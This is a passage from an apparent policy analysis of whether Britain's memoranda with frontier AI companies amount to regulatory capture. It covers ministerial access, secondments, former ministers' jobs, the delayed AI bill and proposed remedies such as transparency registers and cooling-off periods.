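Checking one company's model against another's would work much less well if all the developers wanted the same thing. Most of the technology companies that responded to the copyright consultation favoured an exception for training, so a model from Google would be a poor check on one from OpenAI. Models from different companies also learn from similar data and may make the same mistakes about sarcasm or campaign letters. Agreement between them would therefore be weak evidence that both were right. An open model would help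 more with secrecy, because the government could run it on its own computers, but Meta and Mistral, which release open models, also have views on regulation.

Using only human analysts for AI policy removes the model's influence completely, and the copyright consultation shows that a government can do this. The extra staff time is tolerable if only a few consultations need it. By the government's figures, analysing the average consultation takes about 150 days of staff time, and Britain holds only a small number on AI each year.

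Human analysts can also introduce errors and bias. In i.AI's early test, human reviewers made procedural errors in almost 2.5% of cases, such as missing a response or putting a label in the wrong place. Officials may want the result their minister wants. In the copyright case they reported 3% support for the minister's preferred option, which is encouraging, but the figure came from an online survey and would have been hard to disguise.

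The hardest part is deciding which consultations count as AI policy. Rules on electricity for data centres, online safety or cloud computing could be worth a great deal to a model's maker even if their titles don't mention AI. A workable test would be whether the company, or another company in its group, would gain or lose directly from the decision. Under that test, the Department of Transportation would not use Gemini to analyse rules on self-driving cars but could use it for rules on railway crossings.

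The ban would also have to cover general-purpose assistants. An official who avoids Consult but asks Copilot to summarise 144 long submissions would recreate the same problem, with no evaluation of the tool. Britain's promise on copyright excluded all AI and automated tools, and any permanent rule should be similarly broad.

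## The charge of regulatory capture

Critics often describe the memoranda as regulatory capture. People use that phrase for anything from bribery to officials being too friendly with the companies, and whether the charge holds depends a good deal on which meaning the critics intend.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its modern form in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his conclusion that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler expected industries to seek regulation because a government can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out competitors or holding up prices. Each company in a small industry, he reasoned, gains a lot from such a rule and will spend money to get it, while millions of customers each lose too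 little to organise against it.

Most critics of the British memoranda fear the opposite, that AI companies will use their influence to avoid regulation. Both can happen in the same industry. A large developer might oppose a law that lets officials stop a release but support paperwork requirements that its smaller rivals can't afford.

Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the research gives a broad and a narrow definition of capture. In the broad sense, capture is the process by which special interests affect any kind of state intervention. That would include the musicians and authors who opposed the government's copyright plan, and nearly all successful lobbying. In the narrow sense, capture occurs when regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies responsible for controlling them. This hardly fits AI companies in Britain, because they compete with each other and the country has no frontier AI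 regulator.

Carpenter and Moss, two Harvard scholars who edited a book on preventing capture, tried to make the idea testable. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes their complaint that most people who allege capture never rigorously establish what caused what. Under their definition, a critic has to show three things:

1. There is a public interest in the matter, which the critic can state and defend.
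2. Regulation has moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, consistently or repeatedly.
3. The industry intended this and took action that caused it.

Causation is the hardest of these to prove. A company can want a weak rule, lobby for it and get it when ministers would have chosen the same rule anyway. Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter for the point that a rule can match one group's preferences without that group having captured anyone.

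Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system, and weak when industry influence makes regulation worse but still worth having. In the book's conclusion, they reject the older view that powerful firms always buy their regulators and defeat the public interest.

An industry can capture the rules officials make, the information they rely on or their outlook. When it captures rules, it gets a law weakened, delayed or written to suit it. When it captures information, officials still make their own decisions but depend on the industry for facts. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described one version, in which companies send an agency so much technical material that only other well-funded groups can keep up. The law professor James Kwak wrote about capture of outlook, which he called cultural capture.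 Officials come to see the world as the industry does because they admire its people or move in the same circles. This can happen without anyone lying or paying, and the officials sincerely believe they are serving the public.

### How influence reaches AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, an early study of these channels. The researchers asked them what outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mainly about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others.

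| Channel | What it involves | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems policymakers work on | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or otherwise influencing researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious people | 7 |
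| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

The counts show how many experts raised a channel, not how often it works. Seventeen people is a small sample, and critics of the industry may be more willing than others to discuss capture. The ranking is still informative, because agenda-setting came up more often than lobbying and is harder to detect. A company that keeps a subject off the agenda never has to argue about it in public. The memoranda could plausibly keep subjects off the agenda, since each one lists work for officials to do with a company, and none of the British lists includes drafting binding rules for frontier developers.

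Tran and colleagues later tested one of the channels with better data, studying public comments on 40 American requests for views on AI. If companies were capturing information through these comments, theirs should have contained the most technical evidence. But businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. The researchers found little support for public comments alone being a means of information capture.

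This is somewhat reassuring, but a company with direct access to a minister has less need to support its public comments with citations. Tran and colleagues also cite earlier research in which well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They mention Yew and Judge's argument, which bears directly on the memoranda, that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour the companies.

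*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) takes a much harsher view. It maps both industry interference and "government complicity", and describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. The word "complicity" usefully corrects the usual story, in which companies act and officials merely give in, because a minister who wants an investment announcement may seek out the company first. But on Carpenter and Moss's test, a government that weakens its own rules without any push from industry has made bad policy and has not been captured.

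### Access to ministers

The charge against the British government is that AI companies have access to ministers and officials that other people lack, that officials come to depend on the companies, and that ministers therefore weaken or delay rules that would constrain the companies. Both sides accept that the companies have access. They disagree mostly about whether access and dependence cause ministers to weaken or delay the rules.

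The Guardian analysed government records in May 2025 and counted 28 meetings in six months between Peter Kyle and people from or close to the technology sector, almost 70% more than his Conservative predecessor had held. Part of the increase came about because DSIT had taken over the government's digital services in 2024 and had more reason to meet suppliers. Kyle also dined with Sam Altman in March and April 2025, a few months before they signed the OpenAI memorandum. The Treasury held its own session with technology firms in February 2026. These meetings are evidence of access, but establishing influence would require knowing their agendas and what ministers did afterwards.

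AI company leaders continued to have access to the prime minister after Starmer's government. On 28 November 2026, two days before setting out his plans for AI safety, Andy Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, and he planned to call Altman too. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he pressed Amodei and Hassabis on the risks and on what governments should be doing. It is normal for a prime minister to consult them, and Burnham also took advice from AISI and had it publish a letter setting out the risks. But few critics of the companies can expect to give a prime minister their views two days before he announces a policy. The Cohere memorandum puts one kind of access in writing, in a clause on "informing the development of policy positions" in defence.

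### Staff who change sides

Secondments, in which one organisation lends staff to another, bring outsiders closer to policy than meetings do. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* revealed that senior staff from the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy, had worked inside DSIT, as had staff from the Ellison Institute of Technology and the AI company Faculty. TBI also hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then lent that person straight back to the same job.

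openDemocracy called this a potential loophole in the rules on former civil servants. Those rules are supposed to stop people who leave from lobbying their old colleagues, and they don't anticipate a leaver who returns to the same desk on someone else's payroll. None of the three organisations is a frontier AI company, so the link to the memoranda is indirect. Larry Ellison founded the Ellison Institute and has given TBI large sums, and his company Oracle is OpenAI's partner in Stargate. That gives him an interest in British AI policy, but doesn't show that the secondees served it.

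Three better-known people have gone to work for the companies themselves.

Rishi Sunak became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. As prime minister he had hosted the first AI safety summit and created the institute that became AISI. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted former ministers' jobs, noted in its *Business Appointment Application* (2025) that he had met Anthropic only once in office, at a roundtable with other companies, and that Britain signed the memorandum after he left. It therefore concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward.

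ACOBA worried more about what Sunak might do for Anthropic next. It thought people could reasonably fear that the company was getting unfair access during an intense debate over how to regulate AI. It told him not to lobby or contact the government on Anthropic's behalf, or advise on government contracts, for two years after he left office. He also had to limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics. Anthropic agreed in writing, and Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity that he and his wife had set up.

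These conditions are sensible, but the two-year restrictions ran from Sunak's departure from office in July 2024, so they ended in July 2026, only ten months after ACOBA's advice. They ended just as Britain got a new prime minister and the argument over an AI law was about to intensify. Sunak must still keep privileged information to himself, and as an MP he may not lobby for pay.

George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, now runs OpenAI for Countries. The rules on former ministers' jobs last for two years, so they stopped applying to him in 2018. After a decade, he probably has few useful secrets. He is more likely to be valuable to OpenAI because he knows how finance ministries work and ministers take his calls. He would still have both advantages after any waiting period of a reasonable length.

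The most difficult conflict of interest involves Matt Clifford. He advised Starmer on AI and wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the strategy that the memoranda are supposed to advance. In 2026 he took a senior role at Anthropic, which Chi Onwurah described as "a global lobbying role", while intending to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI. In her September letter to Narayan, published by the House of Commons, Onwurah called holding both positions a clear conflict of interest. She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having Clifford step out of particular decisions. No reply on these points appears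 to be public.

Clifford's later job doesn't show that he wrote the plan in order to help Anthropic. The plan favoured AI adoption in general, and he had invested in and promoted British technology companies for years. But as ARIA's chair, he learns which researchers and ideas look promising before the public does, and an AI company could use that knowledge even if he never voted on a grant that concerned it. Rules on leaving government wouldn't solve this problem, because he still chairs ARIA.

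### How much does the government depend on the companies?

The government's dependence on AI companies is more uneven than the companies' access to government. DSIT ran no trials with OpenAI in the memorandum's first seven months, so it can't have come to rely on the company through trials in that period. Policy tools such as Consult could introduce bias, but officials can change the model they use.

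AISI is much more exposed to this charge. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements, including the lack of any legal power to access models. They warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

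The country as a whole also relies on foreign models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that Britain has no general-purpose developer of its own and needs fast access to American and Chinese models, partly to defend itself against cyberattacks. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. These figures give some support to Jonathan Reynolds's warning that Britain could lose access. But the European Union, which has binding rules, is only four percentage points above Britain. Other laws could account for some of that gap, so a British frontier law might affect an even smaller share of releases.

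### The missing AI bill

If the companies' influence has weakened any British rule, it is most likely the law that Labour promised in 2024. According to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill*, the party's election manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

The new government's first legislative programme, in July 2024, repeated the intention but included no bill. In November Kyle said he would legislate the following year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding, and promised to consult on the proposals "shortly". In February 2025, the month he signed with Anthropic, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill while they sought to align with the new Trump administration. They later postponed the short bill in favour of a wider one, which Chambers' *UK AI bill loading considerations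 for general counsel* expected in May 2026 at the earliest. PoliticsHome complained that the consultation had still not happened more than a year after Kyle promised it.

In January 2026 Narayan declined to give a timetable, telling Parliament that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions" (Parallel Parliament). The next session opened on 13 May without an AI bill (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, 2026).

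Burnham's arrival changed the tone more than the timetable. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. Four days later, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support a backbencher's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but was considering narrower measures.

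Narayan then gave his reasons at Labour's autumn conference. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain lacked the power and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

This argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a civil claim from the owners, but that is not a ban on training. Moreover, the main purpose of the promised bill is to protect the public from frontier models. Most of these reach Britain from abroad, so the public would need protection even if nobody trained one in the country.

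But the argument's weakness doesn't suggest that a company supplied it. AI developers have spent years trying to persuade governments that training on copyrighted work is or should be lawful, so they would hardly want a minister to call it illegal. Narayan more probably chose the argument because it would let him avoid introducing a bill.

Narayan sounded firmer in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, saying, "We will legislate wherever necessary." *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reported his warning that Britain was likely to suffer a major cyberattack like the Australian breach. A week later the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As Smith reads it, the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those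 that refused.

The amendment is much narrower than the manifesto pledge. Smith explains that it would apply to a developer as a critical supplier, for example because an energy company or data centre uses its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* adds that secondary legislation and consultation with industry will follow. The details will therefore depend on technical questions that AI companies understand better than officials, and capture of information would do the most damage on such questions. The bill had not passed by the end of November.

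On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, that international principles should come before a British AI law. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government still has no timetable for its own bill. If it waits for the summit, more than three years will have passed since the manifesto.

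### Does the delay meet the test?

The shift in policy is easy to show. Labour promised binding rules for a handful of companies, and more than two years later none are in force. The rules have also been delayed repeatedly, and Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires repetition.

The manifesto is a reasonable measure of the public interest, because ministers chose the promise themselves and voters elected them on it. One challenge to this measure comes from Dickinson, who argues that laws written for a specific new technology tend to protect established companies and age badly, and that general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence, usually suffice. If he is right, the delay benefited the public. His argument is less convincing for frontier models, where the feared harm may be too large for a court to compensate afterwards. The MPs on the business committee evidently disagree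 with him, since they recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

No public document shows that ministers dropped or delayed the bill because a company asked them to. The memoranda are also unlikely to have caused the delay originally, since the government had left the bill out of its first programme seven months before it signed with Anthropic. The memoranda may have helped to prolong the delay. Companies also had access to ministers long before they signed anything and may have influenced the bill then, but neither possibility has been shown to be true.

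It isn't clear what the companies wanted. Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly welcomed some binding rules, but public statements don't always reflect what a company wants. In 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for regulation around the world.

The copyright dispute counts against the claim that the companies control British policy. They had the same access on that subject and a lot of money at stake, yet ministers abandoned the option the industry favoured. But musicians, authors and publishers organised against the developers on copyright, whereas no industry of comparable size loses money when Britain has no frontier safety law. Both outcomes are consistent with a government that gives way to the strongest lobby, or with one that listened to the evidence in each case.

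### Other explanations for the delay

Growth policy explains a good deal. Starmer's government wanted investment, and Kirkwood describes how it looked largely to America for it. In December 2024 ministers asked more than a dozen regulators for ideas to promote growth, including some with little connection to AI. The following month they replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. Critics saw the appointment as evidence of capture, but it fits the growth explanation at least as well, since ministers were pressing regulators of many industries in the same way.

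American pressure explains the timing better. Donald Trump was elected in November 2024, the same month Kyle promised legislation, and the reported delay came a month after Trump took office. His administration has threatened tariffs on countries whose taxes or regulations it considers discriminatory towards American companies. Kirkwood reports that it later threatened 100% tariffs over digital services taxes. Britain still had its digital services tax as of October 2026, though ministers were willing to discuss it. The British government was trying to protect car and steel exports, which gave it a reason to postpone a law aimed mainly at American AI companies.

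This explanation doesn't entirely clear the companies, because they also lobby in Washington, and an American developer could get a British rule delayed that way without speaking to a British minister. But the White House doesn't simply act on the companies' behalf, as its export controls on Anthropic showed.

Ministers may also simply believe in their policy. In February 2026 Narayan told Parliament that existing regulators should regulate the vast majority of AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament). In May he listed the government's three ways of ensuring responsible development: AISI, a stronger market for testing and assurance, and regulation at the point of use (Parallel Parliament). Sunak's government had already relied on existing regulators in its March 2023 white paper, two months before Sunak met Amodei and other AI executives at the roundtable ACOBA mentioned. The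 policy has survived several changes of minister and one change of governing party.

Sincere belief doesn't rule out capture of outlook, which works by changing what officials believe. To distinguish capture from independently formed belief, one would have to know where the belief came from and whether ministers seriously considered the alternative. The 2023 white paper suggests that much of the belief came from an older British preference for light regulation. But that general preference doesn't explain why Labour promised something different in 2024 and then drifted back.

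Ministers have also regulated technology companies when the harm was visible and voters were angry. In his October speech, Narayan cited a social media ban for under-16s and action against AI-generated intimate images. The cyber amendment followed OpenAI's intrusions in the summer. The government seems to act after a scandal and otherwise put growth and American relations first, which looks different from being under the industry's control. Companies benefit from these priorities whether or not they caused them. The public evidence does not prove capture, but it supports a much stronger case that ministers left the companies with too little oversight.

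### The government's replies

Ministers can argue that they have to talk to the companies, because a government that refused would write worse rules and because AISI's testing relies on the developers' help. That testing had covered more than 30 models by December 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025). The argument is convincing but limited. Officials need Anthropic or OpenAI to explain their own models, but they don't need either company's opinion on whether Britain should regulate them any more than they need the opinions of academics, insurers and trade unions.

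The memoranda also bind no one. Engadget pointed out that the OpenAI text left the government free to accept an offer from Anthropic. This answers a complaint about exclusive deals but does little to answer one about influence, since hardly any of the channels that Wei and colleagues' experts described, such as agenda-setting, depends on an enforceable promise.

Having several signatories offers better protection. Britain has memoranda with four competing developers, so none can easily present its own interest as the industry's, and officials can check one company's claims against another's. But this protection disappears when all four want the same thing. Carpenter and Moss define capture in terms of an industry's interests, so four companies asking for the same weak rule would fit the definition better than one company doing so.

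Narayan gave a more general assurance in an April 2026 letter to Onwurah, writing that large technology companies "do not possess sovereign authority" and are subject to laws set by Parliament, according to Computer Weekly's *Science, Innovation and Technology committee chair questions UK's tech sovereignty approach* (2026). That is true, but Parliament has passed no law on frontier safety, so the companies have few legal obligations in that area.

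In a poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 84% of people worried that the government would put the technology sector's interests ahead of the public's when regulating AI. A poll can't show that ministers have done this, and few respondents are likely to have read a memorandum. People also tend to agree with a worry when a pollster suggests it to them. Even so, such a large majority matters in practice, because if the government one day decides, for good reasons, that a model is safe to release, many people will suspect that the developer talked it into the decision.

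The essay *Reverse regulatory capture* describes companies that warn of capture in order to oppose regulation. If people believe that any regulator will end up working for Google, they may decide not to create one, which could benefit Google. The same evidence of influence can therefore support either an independent regulator or no regulator, depending partly on how strong one expects capture to be.

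### Remedies

British departments already publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually every quarter and with a few words describing each meeting. The lists mostly leave out officials below the most senior, though much of the work under a memorandum is between engineers and middle-ranking civil servants. Departments could publish these contacts within a month, along with the subject and any documents the company supplied. Governments can also get companies to report these contacts themselves, as Canada does through its lobbying register.

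Better records would make the causal part of Carpenter and Moss's test easier to apply, because an outsider could compare the dates of meetings with changes to a bill. They would also help ministers who had behaved properly. They would not stop anyone from exerting influence. The main drawback is that some conversations would move to private dinners and messaging apps, so the rules would have to cover those too.

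Cooling-off periods, which restrict what people can do after they leave office, would have helped less in the cases that have attracted attention. Britain's two-year period ended early in Sunak's time at Anthropic and long before Osborne joined OpenAI. Canada bars former ministers and senior officials from lobbying for five years. A similar British rule would have covered Sunak until 2029, but it would also need better enforcement. ACOBA, the committee that advised former ministers, had no power to punish them. The government closed it in October 2025 and divided its work between two other bodies. The government now expects ministers who seriously breach the rules to repay their severance money, which is small compared with a technology company's salary.

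Longer restrictions would make it harder for AISI to recruit. It needs people who understand frontier models, and many of them come from the companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Fewer such people would take a job at AISI if it meant five years away from the industry. A ban on lobbying former colleagues would do less harm to recruitment than a ban on working for a developer. For secondees and people in Clifford's position, the simplest rule would be that nobody may work for a frontier AI company while holding a senior public post that deals with AI.

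Independent expertise would do more than either of these measures, because the government would rely less on what the companies tell it. Wei and colleagues recommend building this expertise in government and civil society, with funding that doesn't come from industry. Britain is better placed to do this than most countries. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the latest Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier models and for cyber defence, including the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement did not break down the sum, so AISI's share could be modest.

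The business committee found that AISI had no legal right to test models. Such a right would reduce AISI's dependence on developers more than extra funding would, because a developer can refuse access however much money AISI has. The right would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or customers in Britain, but Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have both.

Some people doubt that one official body could stay independent for long. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues against a central regulator and proposes that governments license several private bodies to certify developers. A developer that opted in would get protection from lawsuits over its users' misuse. Competition between the private bodies would prevent a single captured agency from controlling all oversight. But developers would choose their certifiers,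 as banks chose the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and those agencies gave notoriously generous ratings. The scheme would depend on the safeguards Ball includes to stop certifiers from lowering their standards to attract developers.

The easiest remedy is the consultation that Kyle promised in 2024. If the government published a set of proposals, the companies could make their case in public alongside everyone else. Ministers would then have to explain in writing why they had accepted or rejected each argument, which would give critics better evidence than meeting counts.
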